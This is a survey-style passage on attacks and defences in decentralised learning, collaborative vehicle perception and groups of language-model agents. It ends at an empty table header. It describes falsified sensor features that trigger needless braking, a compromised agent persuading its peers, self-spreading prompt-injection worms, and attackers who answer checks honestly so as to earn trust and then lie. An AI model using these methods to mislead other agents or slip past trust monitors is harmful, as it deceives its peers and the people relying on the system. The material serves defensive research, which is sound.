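*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) combines robust training with privacy. Nodes find an approximate median of each parameter by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. If the values range from −1 to 1, the first question is whether a node's value is at most 0. If more than half the nodes answer yes, the median is at most 0, and the next question is whether the value is at most −0.5. Eleven questions narrow the range to an interval about 0.001 wide. A compromised node can lie, but each lie changes the count by only one, however extreme a value the attacker wants to send.

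Small committees of nodes count the answers and pass the totals up a tree. Each answer is split into encrypted shares, so committee members can sum the answers without reading them. They add random noise to the total before revealing it. The method tolerates the compromise of fewer than a quarter of all nodes. In tests with up to a million participants, the busiest node sent and received almost 1,000 times less data than with the closest competing method.

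A committee has a similar position to a relay in a tree of sensors, but an attacker has to capture at least a third of its members to break the guarantee. The members are chosen at random, so this is very unlikely if the attacker selects its victims before they are chosen, as Touat and colleagues assume. Their network sets up the committees once and keeps them, so an attacker who could select victims later might concentrate on one small committee near the top.

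### Training against altered inputs

Robust aggregation protects the training process, but a correctly trained detector can still misclassify an image that an attacker has slightly altered. To address this, a node can use adversarial training, in which it finds a small change to each image that greatly increases the model's error, then trains the model to classify the altered image correctly.

*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to peers without a server. Each node trains on its own altered images and then averages its model with its neighbours' by consensus or diffusion. The table gives the share of altered test images that the models misclassified. The networks had 30 nodes for handwritten digits and 25 for CIFAR-10.

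| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial, each node alone | 24.6% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, all data in one place | 9.9% | 69.5% |
| Adversarial, peers using diffusion | 8.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial, peers using consensus | 8.2% | 57.8% |

The peers did better than a single computer with all the data, even though they had no more information. Cao and colleagues suggest that averaging between peers leads to parameters that can change slightly without greatly increasing the error, and such models tend to perform better on unfamiliar inputs. Even so, the best CIFAR-10 models misclassified more than half the altered images.

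This training doesn't protect against a node that sends its neighbours false information. The nodes still combine their models by a weighted average, so the proof by Blanchard and colleagues applies to each of them. A compromised neighbour can send whatever model moves the average to the attacker's target, however carefully the honest nodes have trained. Cao and colleagues make the same distinction and leave such nodes to other work.

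A compromised node can even undo the training that protects the shared model against altered images. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes how to do this with model replacement, in which a single participant scales up the difference between the protected shared model and an unprotected one so that the server's average becomes the unprotected model. This requires the attacker to have an unprotected model already, which the paper considers an unrealistic assumption, so it also examines how a few cooperating participants could extract one during training. If they succeed, the other nodes install a detector that may still perform well on ordinary images but is again vulnerable to altered ones.

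## Vehicles that share what they see, 2021 to 2026

A car's sensors can't detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but another car across the street may have a clear view. In collaborative perception, vehicles share what they detect by radio, typically 10 to 20 times a second. Each vehicle combines the messages it receives with its own measurements, so it acts as its own fusion centre as well as a sensor for the others. One compromised vehicle can send false data to all the others, and a car that relies on that data may brake for nothing or fail to brake when it should.

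Sharing data greatly improves detection when no vehicle is compromised. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated five vehicles with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. They scored detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. A vehicle scored 56.4 alone and 80.7 with sharing. When an attacker falsified the data of two vehicles, the score fell to between 10.7 and 17.0, depending on the attack, which is far below what the vehicle scored alone.

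### What one vehicle can add or erase

Vehicles can share raw sensor data, finished detections or intermediate features.

If vehicles share raw data, the receiver merges everyone's laser points into one cloud and searches it for objects. To add a fake car, a compromised vehicle calculates where its laser beams would have hit a real one and sends those points. Erasing a car is harder because the attacker can withhold its own points but can't delete those from honest vehicles, so it has to add points that confuse the detector. Few designers choose to share raw data, because it needs so much bandwidth.

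A finished detection is a box with a position, a size and a confidence score. An attacker can add a fake car by adding a box to its message. Leaving out a box hides an object only if no other node reports it. But when two boxes overlap, the receiver usually keeps the one with the higher confidence score, so the attacker can replace an honest node's box with a higher-scoring one placed slightly to the side.

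Most research concerns sharing intermediate features, which take less bandwidth than raw data and keep more detail than bounding boxes. Each vehicle's neural network turns its scan into an overhead map with a list of numbers for each cell, and the receiver's network combines the maps. As in a neural network split between devices, an attacker can alter these numbers directly to add, erase or move an object. However, honest vehicles' features for the same cells can counteract the altered numbers when the maps are combined.

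Some designs give false features an advantage. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Where2comm, a system that saves bandwidth by sending only the map regions that matter most for detection. The receiver multiplies the weight of each message by a confidence map calculated from the sender's own features. If an attacker makes false features look informative, the system is therefore more likely to send them and the receiver gives them more weight. Consensus schemes in which each node sets its own weight have the same weakness.

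### From random errors to a chosen target

Tu and colleagues (2021) attacked shared features by repeatedly adjusting them to increase the receiver's errors. According to He and colleagues, an attacker who controlled a few vehicles could cause severe missed and false detections. The attacker could not choose which objects the receiver would miss or falsely detect.

In a USENIX Security paper, Zhang and several coauthors (2024) made the attack selective by letting the attacker choose where to add a false car or which real car to hide. To keep up with live traffic, the attack makes one adjustment per frame, starting from the previous frame's result.

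Both papers measured success one frame at a time, but a car's software tracks each object over many frames and predicts its path before deciding whether to brake. A false object that lasts one frame may have no effect, while a small error repeated over several frames can change the prediction.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack designed around such small errors. The attacker picks a real car beside the victim and makes it appear to drift into the victim's lane. For each frame, the attacker simulates four laser scanners around the false position and calculates the features that a car there would produce. Honest vehicles still send features for the true position, so the attacker multiplies its own by between 1.2 and 3 to outweigh them. A small neural network then corrects the result. This all takes 36 milliseconds, so it finishes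 within one frame.

In 300 simulated cases with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the attack succeeded 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the victim's perception model. An attack counted as successful if the overlap between the detected box and the intended box was more than half the total area they covered. Adding honest vehicles reduced the effect only slightly, because the enlarged features still outweighed theirs. Using different perception models didn't help either, since an attack prepared on one model succeeded 87.5% of the time against another.

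The 2024 method, adapted to this task, succeeded in only 9% to 15% of the simulated cases. Even that probably overstates its effect, because its average overlap with the intended position was no better than without an attack. If the attack is meant to shift a two-metre-wide car half a metre sideways, the car's original box already overlaps the intended position enough to count as a success. Some of the newer attack's successes may count for the same reason.

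### From a shifted box to the brakes

To avoid detection in moving traffic, the attacker shifted the car by at most half a metre in each of three frames. This caused an error of about 1.4 metres in the victim's tracking, which the prediction software enlarged to an average of 3 to 5 metres over the next two seconds.

Zhang and colleagues counted a case as dangerous if the predicted path came within three metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19% to 50% of tests on 102 simulated scenes, but in 7% to 11% of tests on 45 scenes recorded with real vehicles.

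The attack may be at least as strong on real sensor data as in simulation. Without an attack, the smallest predicted distance between the cars was about 7 metres in the real recordings and 4.6 metres in the simulated ones, so a car in the real recordings had to appear to move much further to count as dangerous. The attack reduced the average distance by 0.4 to 0.7 metres in the real recordings and by 0.2 to 0.9 metres in simulation.

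A recording can't show how the victim car would react, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the car's software controls the brakes. The victim braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs and lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In another test, a stopped car slightly blocked the lane, and the attacker made it appear to be outside the lane. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before the collision.

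These simulations had only two vehicles sharing data, the victim and the attacker, so no other vehicle could contradict the false data. The attack would probably cause fewer errors if several honest vehicles were also sharing, though the single-frame tests suggest the difference might be small.

### Vehicles that share sentences

In *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), vehicles exchange written descriptions instead of features. A language model in each car describes the scene, the nearby objects and what the car intends to do. It then chooses an action based on the car's own camera images and the other cars' messages.

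Gao and colleagues tested four such cars in 32 CARLA scenarios. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation. Hitting a vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6, and hitting a pedestrian halves it.

| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sharing | 55.94 | 72.1% | 0.51 |
| No sharing | 34.72 | 55.7% | 1.04 |
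| Lost messages | 39.60 | 58.0% | 1.49 |
| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.30 | 58.1% | 0.58 |
| Falsified messages | 30.31 | 42.6% | 0.55 |
| Falsified messages, with defence | 51.27 | 62.5% | 0.49 |

Cars that received falsified messages scored lower than cars that shared nothing. They completed much less of the route, although they had about half as many vehicle collisions per kilometre.

The 4.4-point gap between driving alone and driving with falsified messages is small enough to treat with caution. When Gao and colleagues gave cars without messages 4,096 meaningless characters to read, the score rose by more than that, from 34.72 to 40.02. They suggest that longer input gives a language model more computation before it answers. This may also explain why adding forged vehicles to the falsified messages made the attack less damaging, with a score of 35.13.

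The defence uses language models to look for dangerous instructions in each message, compare the message with the car's own camera image, and check it against earlier messages and those from other cars. These checks took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, while Gao and colleagues give the latency requirement for driving as 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator paused until every model had answered, so the delay didn't lower the score. On a real road, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 10 to 43 metres before the checks finished.

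None of these attacks took place in moving traffic. Zhang and colleagues used real recordings from instrumented vehicles but inserted the false features afterwards. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperative driving and found that evaluation still relies mostly on simulations, selected benchmarks and offline tests. The danger and braking rates above therefore aren't estimates of how often an attack would succeed on a road.

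### Sampling vehicles until their results agree

ROBOSAC, which Yiming Li and colleagues presented in 2023, uses the receiver's own sensors as a reference. The receiver first detects objects alone. It then picks a random group of other vehicles, combines their data with its own and compares the two sets of detections:

similarity = matched objects / (objects in set 1 + objects in set 2 − matched objects).

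If the similarity is high enough, the receiver accepts the group. Otherwise it draws another.

The more vehicles the receiver keeps, the more random draws it needs to find a group with no compromised vehicles. With 20 other vehicles, four of them compromised, a random group of five is entirely honest 28% of the time, so the receiver needs between three and four draws on average. A group of ten is entirely honest only 4.3% of the time, so it needs about 23. To choose a suitable group size, the receiver needs a rough estimate of the number of attackers.

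The comparison also can't distinguish an invented car from a real one that the receiver can't see. Suppose the receiver detects ten objects on its own, and a group's combined data contains the same ten plus another car. The similarity is 10/11, or 91%, whether the extra car is false or was hidden behind a lorry. A threshold strict enough to reject the false car would also reject the hidden one, which is the kind of information that makes sharing useful. Shifting a car by half a metre doesn't change the similarity if its box in the combined data still matches the receiver's own.

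### Checking the ground and the features

In CAD, the defence from the 2024 USENIX Security paper, each vehicle uses its laser returns to build its own occupancy map, which marks ground as free or occupied. If the combined data places a car on ground that another vehicle marked as free, the system reports a conflict.

CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres to allow for measurement errors. A false car four metres long and two metres wide covers eight square metres of free ground, well above the limit. Shifting a real car of that size half a metre sideways puts only two square metres of it on free ground, so CAD ignores the shift. The check also works only if an honest vehicle can see the place.

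Other defences examine the features. MADE learns from attack-free data how much vehicles' features normally differ, then flags vehicles whose features differ more. LUCIA calculates a trust score from the distances between vehicles' feature maps and gives less weight to outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested these methods against their shifting attack. They set each detector to flag 5% of harmless cases, so a detection rate near 5% in the table is no better than guessing.

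| Defence | Simulated single frames, shifts of 0.5–2 m | Simulated scenes, shifts up to 0.5 m | Real recordings, shifts up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

LUCIA does badly because it averages over the whole map. The attack changes about 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 cells, so the attacker's trust score falls only from 0.509 to 0.494.

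PoseGuard, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, checks only objects that could affect the car's next manoeuvre and whose combined detection differs from the car's own. For each object, it compares the vehicles' features inside its bounding box, which takes less than 5 milliseconds.

PoseGuard mainly detects when an attacker multiplies its features to outweigh honest vehicles. An attacker that leaves its features at normal strength still succeeds in 42% to 68% of the simulated single-frame cases, and PoseGuard then detects only 9% to 15%. An attacker that knows about the defence can therefore accept a lower success rate to become much harder to catch. PoseGuard also can't check a report of an object that the car's own sensors don't detect.

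Several attackers can also make each other look normal if a defence trusts vehicles whose features resemble the others', because similar false features raise all the attackers' trust scores. A study by He and colleagues found that this can happen even when the attackers work independently. Their defence, GLST, compares each vehicle with the group, with local details and with the layout of the scene in the receiver's own features. With four attackers, average precision was still 69, by a more lenient standard than Yu and colleagues used. The simulated scenes have at most five sharing vehicles, so the receiver may have been the only honest one. GLST assumes that the receiver's own data is reliable.

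### Trusting no vehicle in advance

Yu and colleagues drop that assumption, because an attacker can shine a laser into a car's LiDAR and falsify its measurements without breaking into its software. Their method, PRBI, compares the current detections with those it accepted in the previous frame. In their tests, the similarity between consecutive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 during one.

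When the similarity drops, PRBI divides the vehicles into two groups and compares each group's detections with the earlier frame. Every vehicle in a group that passes gets a point. If the groups are random, a given group contains none of k attackers with probability 2⁻ᵏ. PRBI can therefore estimate the number of attackers from η, the fraction of checks that pass:

k ≈ log₂(1/η).

If a quarter of the checks pass, for example, there are probably two attackers. PRBI then puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group so that the other group is more likely to pass. A compromised vehicle whose data always makes its group fail the check never earns a point, and PRBI eventually excludes it.

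Each check requires the car to combine the features and detect objects again. The table gives Yu and colleagues' average number of checks per frame with five vehicles. PASAC is a later sampling method.

| Compromised vehicles out of 5 | ROBOSAC | PASAC | PRBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 2.9 |

PRBI found every compromised vehicle, usually within two to four frames. With two attackers, it also wrongly excluded 6% of the honest vehicles. Average precision recovered to between 68.8 and 71.9, compared with 80.7 without an attack and 56.4 for a car on its own. (The abstract says that PRBI restores precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack, but the results show that these are shares of the lost precision.)

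PRBI still makes few checks per frame in larger groups, but its estimate takes more frames to settle. It took about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, that is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds, by which time many of the vehicles may have driven out of range.

The method also assumes that its first frame is correct. If an attack is already under way when the car starts receiving shared data, the false scene becomes the reference. A gradual attack could also go undetected, because a detected car whose reported position shifts by an extra half metre per frame will usually still match its previous box.

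### Making an honest vehicle look guilty

These defences all treat disagreement as evidence that a vehicle is sending false messages. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this with a physical object that looks different from different directions. The attacker doesn't compromise any vehicle or send any false messages.

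In one version, the attacker tows two parallel boards, about as long as a car, along the road. Laser beams from a vehicle directly behind pass between the boards and hit the ground, so that vehicle reports no car. Vehicles to the side detect the boards as a car. Another version uses a car with its rear reshaped so that a detector fails to recognise the car from behind. In both cases, the vehicle behind accurately reports what its sensors show, but the other vehicles' reports contradict it.

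The damage depends on how the defence handles such a contradiction. MATE, a defence by Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), lowers a vehicle's trust score whenever the vehicle fails to report an object it should be able to see. With the reshaped car in simulated traffic, MATE wrongly distrusted the targeted vehicle in 87.8% of ten-frame runs, compared with 12.9% without the object. In real recordings, the rates were 55.2% with the object added by computer and 27.8% without it. Another defence, MADE, wrongly accused the vehicle in 52.1% of simulated frames with the object and 9.9% without it.

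If a mistake about one object leads the group to distrust a vehicle, the group can lose everything else that vehicle sees. Liu and colleagues measured the largest possible loss by excluding one honest vehicle from every frame. Average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception system.

The attack reduced precision by up to 6.0 points, but much of that loss probably came from the strange object rather than distrust. With MADE, for example, the reshaped car reduced precision by 5.8 points, and a countermeasure that cut wrongful accusations from 52.1% to 9.2% restored only 1.7 of those points.

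In the countermeasure TrustReflect, each vehicle applies the group's defence to its own data and marks any suspicious region as uncertain. The others then ignore that region when they calculate trust. TrustReflect reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%. A compromised vehicle could misuse it by marking a region that only it can see. This would hide a real obstacle there from the others without lowering the compromised vehicle's trust score.

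The attack barely affected ROBOSAC because ROBOSAC compares whole scenes, and one disputed object changes a scene very little. For the same reason, it fails to detect an attacker who shifts a single car. A defence sensitive enough to catch one false object will also react when honest vehicles disagree about one.

Liu and colleagues built simple full-size versions of the two boards and of a panel mounted behind a car. On a closed road with every vehicle stationary, a standard detector missed both from behind but recognised them as vehicles from the side. The objects can therefore mislead a real LiDAR, but the researchers didn't test the loss of trust on a road. They made the computer-optimised shapes only as 1:35 scale models.

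### How far the harm travels

A false message normally misleads only the vehicles that receive it directly. In the system Yu and colleagues describe, each vehicle sends features from its own sensors and keeps the combined result to itself, so a deceived car doesn't pass the false object on. Vehicles lose this protection if they forward the combined features. Where2comm allows several rounds of exchange, and in such a design false features could travel one link further each round.

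An attack can still directly reach vehicles over a large area. Gao and colleagues simulated radio messages with a range of 200 metres, enough to cover a whole junction. But a false object matters mainly to vehicles whose path it would cross, and shifting a car's apparent position towards one lane threatens only the traffic in that lane.

Braking can affect vehicles that never received the message, including ones that don't share data at all. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the victim lost 11.7 km/h in about a second. If a driver behind it was travelling at the same initial speed and took a second and a half to react, the gap would shrink by about three metres in that time. That is harmless at a safe distance but could cause a collision if the driver was following closely.

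Most of the harm to perception ends soon after the false messages stop, because new measurements arrive in every frame. The prediction software in Zhang and colleagues' tests used the previous two seconds of tracking, so a false drift could affect its predictions for about two seconds. A lowered trust score can last longer if the defence carries it over from one encounter to the next.

### Driving on one vehicle's own sensors

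A car that suspects an attack can ignore all messages and use only its own sensors. This keeps out false data, but the car loses other vehicles' view of everything hidden from it. Cars in SafeCoop collided with other vehicles about twice as often per kilometre when they drove without messages as when they shared honestly.

The car could choose for each object whether to trust its own measurement or those of other cars. If it has a clear view of a neighbouring car, trusting its own measurement would defeat the half-metre shift. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is not yet a reliable way to decide when a car's own view is good enough while keeping the benefit of sharing for hidden objects.

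The car's own sensors cannot measure the pedestrian behind the lorry. If only one other vehicle can see that spot, nobody can confirm or refute its report. Always believing such reports would let a dishonest vehicle make the car brake at will, while never believing them would cause the car to miss real pedestrians. Settling the matter by vote takes three witnesses, at least two of them honest, as it does for conflicting copies of a report in a tree network, but here the witnesses also need an equally good view.

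## Networks of language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task, often with tools such as a web browser. Several agents can work on one question by exchanging messages for a few rounds before giving a joint answer. Unlike sensors, which exchange numbers, these agents also exchange reasons, so a compromised agent's arguments can lead the others to abandon a correct answer.

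*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack spread from one compromised agent in a group of six running Gemini 3 Flash. A user wanted to send a text message, and the agents had to choose one of five tools by name. All five honest agents first chose the right one, SMS_v2. The compromised agent argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the tool they needed was petFood. It could write to only one other agent, the hub of a star network. The hub switched to petFood after one round and the other four after two, and all five still favoured it when the discussion ended eight rounds later.

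### Persuasion and self-copying messages

The honest agents in this example repeat a false answer because the attacker has persuaded them. The attacker doesn't control their programs or instructions, and the agents start fresh on the next question.

Language models can wrongly treat text in their input as instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that a model will read. If the instructions include an order to copy them into the agent's own messages, every recipient can become a new sender. The self-copying message then spreads between sensor nodes like a worm, but it relies on models following the instructions rather than on a flaw in the program code.

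Two papers from 2024 were early demonstrations of attacks that spread between agents. *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, used a single image that makes a model ignore its safety rules, and the paper's title gives the scale as one million agents. If every carrier passes the image to one new agent per round, the number of carriers doubles each round and exceeds a million after 20 rounds. Growth slows near the end, when carriers mostly meet agents that already have the image. *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, studied instructions that pass from one language model to another within a group of agents.

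Adding honest agents can dilute the influence of one persuader, but it also gives a self-copying message more agents to spread through. Restricting what agents can send works better against self-copying messages than against persuasion. For example, an agent that may send only a letter from A to E can't pass on hidden instructions, but it can still pass on a wrong answer.

### An opinion model with stubborn agents

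Abedini and colleagues describe persuasion with a formula that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed to describe how opinions form in groups of people. Each agent i holds a belief bᵢ, which is a probability for each possible answer. After every round, the belief becomes

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1−γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1−γᵢ)(1−αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

- sᵢ is the agent's initial belief, before it has read any messages.
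- γᵢ, its stubbornness, is the weight it keeps giving to that initial belief.
- αᵢ sets how strongly it holds on to its current belief.
- wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that it gives to neighbour j. These shares add up to 1.

For example, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, an agent's new belief is 20% its initial belief, 60% its current belief and 20% the average of its neighbours' beliefs.

If the honest agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its answer eventually brings them all to that answer, as a stubborn node does in plain consensus. Stubbornness pulls an honest agent back towards its initial belief, so it settles somewhere between that belief and the unchanging agent's answer. Where it settles depends on the peer pull ψ, which is the weight on neighbours divided by the combined weight on neighbours and the initial belief. In the example above, both weights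 are 20%, so ψ is 0.5.

The table applies the formula to six agents, one of them a completely stubborn attacker. The honest agents initially give the attacker's answer a probability of zero, and every agent weights its neighbours equally. Each value is the average probability that the honest agents end up giving to the attacker's answer. Abedini and colleagues derive solutions for the star and the fully connected network, and the values for the ring and the chain come from solving the same equations.

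| Attacker's position | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 50% | 90% |
| Fully connected network | 17% | 64% |
| Ring | 15% | 57% |
| Leaf of a star | 8% | 47% |
| End of a chain | 7% | 35% |

An attacker at the hub does the most damage because the other agents receive messages only from the hub, much as a relay near the top of a tree network covers many sensors. Adding agents to the star doesn't help, but in a fully connected network of 100 agents, the 64% in the table falls to 8%.

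### How well the model predicts the agents

The agents in the tests discuss a question in ordinary language, without doing any of these calculations, and report their beliefs after each round. The researchers then look for the values of γ, α and w that best reproduce those beliefs.

Abedini and colleagues tested six language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 100 from ToolBench, where agents choose a suitable tool for a request. Each discussion lasted ten rounds.

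When fitted to all ten rounds, the formula had an R² (the share of the variation in beliefs that it explains) of 0.85 to 0.98. When fitted only through round 7, it predicted the last three rounds with an R² ranging from 0.77 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.97 for Qwen3-235B.

That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but the prediction is easier than it sounds because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds. A forecast that nothing changes after round 7 might also do well, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. The formula also needs the first rounds of a discussion to predict the rest, so an operator can't use it to predict in advance how a new language model will behave.

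### Where the attacker sits

Abedini and colleagues then measured how often one attacker changed the honest agents' answers in groups of six. They instructed the attacker to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. Attack success is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the group answers correctly without an attacker.

The table averages the published results over both question sets and four versions of the honest agents' instructions. These versions varied how persuasive and agreeable the agents were.

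| Language model | Attacker at hub of star | Fully connected | Attacker at leaf of star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| Average | 65% | 33% | 24% |

Every model follows the predicted order, but the rates vary widely. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest, is among the easiest to mislead, but so is Gemini 3 Flash. These results give little basis for guessing how well the stronger models released since then would resist being misled.

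The honest agents' instructions matter as much as the choice of model. When the attacker was at the hub, GPT-OSS-120B agents gave up 99% of their correct answers on CommonsenseQA if their instructions made them highly agreeable, but only 15% to 31% if they were moderately agreeable.

According to the formula, less agreeable agents should always be safer. In fully connected groups, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini did the reverse. On ToolBench, the attacker misled 1% to 2% of highly agreeable GPT-5 mini agents and 17% to 28% of moderately agreeable ones. (The paper's caption labels this setting stubbornness, but the attacker's own setting and the other results fit agreeableness.)

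The instructions probably explain this, because they tell highly agreeable agents to move further when several peers agree. In a fully connected group, each honest agent receives answers from four other honest agents, which mostly start with the same correct answer, so following the majority protects it. The formula can't represent this effect because it gives each neighbour a fixed weight, regardless of the other neighbours' answers.

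### Rings, dense networks and hubs

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared a ring, a fully connected network and a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many links and the rest have few. Two agents ran on each of three models, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds, and Jamshidi repeated each test 100 times.

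The table shows the results under attack. The third column gives the estimated number of further false contributions that each false claim leads to. When this number is above 1, false claims multiply.

| Layout | False claims | Further false contributions per claim | False claims with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 0.86 | 5.2% |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 1.13 | 7.3% |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.21 | 8.6% |

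The order matches the opinion model, in which a fully connected network is slightly worse than a ring and much safer than a star with the attacker at its hub. But the exact figures are hard to rely on. The published number of outputs comes to 24 per question, although six agents should produce 30 in five rounds. When one agent is compromised, the rate of false claims rises from 8.2% to 14.6%, a factor of 1.78, but the paper reports 1.28. Also, with only six agents, a "scale-free" network is little more than a network with one or two hubs.

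The two studies differ on the effect of group size. Abedini and colleagues found that the attack generally became less successful as they increased the group from four to eight agents, although adding agents helped least when the attacker was at the hub. Jamshidi found that, without a defence, the rate of false claims rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve.

The difference may come from how many agents the attacker controls. Abedini and colleagues kept one attacker in every group, so the attacker had less influence in larger groups. Jamshidi kept the attack conditions the same but doesn't say whether the number of compromised agents grew with the group. If it did, the attackers' share of messages wouldn't have fallen. The studies' measures also differ, since a false claim can come from an honest agent's mistake as well as from an attacker.

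In Jamshidi's tests, false claims spread further in longer discussions, rising from 8.2% of all claims after one round to 16.1% after ten. An operator who stopped the discussion earlier would limit this but would also give honest agents less time to correct each other.

### Trust scores from test questions

Abedini and colleagues also tested trust scores. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers and scores each agent on the accuracy of its first answers, given before it reads any messages. The owner then attaches the score to the agent's messages and instructs the others to follow the most trusted agents, even when the majority disagrees.

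One version gives the agents ten warm-up questions, sets each agent's score to the square of its accuracy and keeps it fixed. An agent that gets eight right scores 0.64. Another version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A third combines the two.

The table shows attack success, averaged over the star and fully connected layouts. In the last two columns, the attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts to lie.

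| Language model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Both, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well for every model against an attacker who lied from the start. Random checks helped four of the five models but made MiniMax-M2.5 worse, although the paper reports that attack success fell for all five.

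A patient attacker answers all ten warm-up questions correctly, which earns it a score of 1.0 and ranks it above any honest agent that made a mistake. The other agents then follow it because they are instructed to. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the attack success rate from 9% without a defence to 95% with one.

Continued checks reduce the damage, but they take time. If the attacker starts at 1.0 and gets every question wrong, its score under the published formula falls below 0.64 after three updates and to zero after seven. If one question in five is checked, those updates take about 15 and 35 questions on average. Three of the five models still did worse with both methods than with no defence. An attacker who lied about only one kind of question could keep a high score for much longer.

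Abedini and colleagues say that the trust defence preserves cooperation, but they measure only attack success, so it is still unknown how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. The owner also needs correct answers to a fifth of the real questions, which are hard to get because the system is meant to find answers nobody has yet.

Jamshidi reports a loss of accuracy from a related defence, which checks agents' claims against outside evidence, gives less weight to agents that make false claims and disconnects the worst of them. With a strict limit, it disconnected almost two of the six agents on average. False claims fell to 6.1%, from 7.2% under a looser limit, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%, because the group had lost some of the agents that could have corrected its errors.

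The defence depends heavily on the checker. When Jamshidi made 30% of the checker's verdicts wrong at random, accuracy was 79.8%, slightly lower than the 81.2% without any defence. An attacker who biased the checker did more harm than one who compromised an agent.

### Treating persuaded agents separately

Removing the attacker doesn't immediately end the attack, because the agents it has persuaded keep repeating the false answer. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected, meaning that they first answered correctly and later gave a wrong or harmful answer. An infected agent in this sense need not carry a self-copying message like the one in *Agent Smith*.

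One experiment let attackers take part for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers to one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds, attack success under the first defence was 11% higher for attacks on agents' stored memory and 30% higher for attacks through their tools.

An earlier defence, G-Safeguard (Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a neural network to find attackers from the pattern of messages in the group, then cuts their links. INFA-Guard extends this idea. Its neural network takes as input each agent's latest reply, how that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of all the agent's replies. It then estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

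INFA-Guard also uses the network's layout. An agent can pick up a false answer only from a neighbour, so if an agent is flagged as infected but none of its neighbours is flagged, either the alarm is false or the detector has missed a neighbour. If the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection probability isn't rising, INFA-Guard clears it. Otherwise, INFA-Guard marks the most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or as infected.

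It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, which keeps the network's links intact. A separate language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the infected agents' replies so that those agents can recover in later rounds.

The table shows the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds in randomly linked groups. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

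| Test | GPT-4o-mini: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
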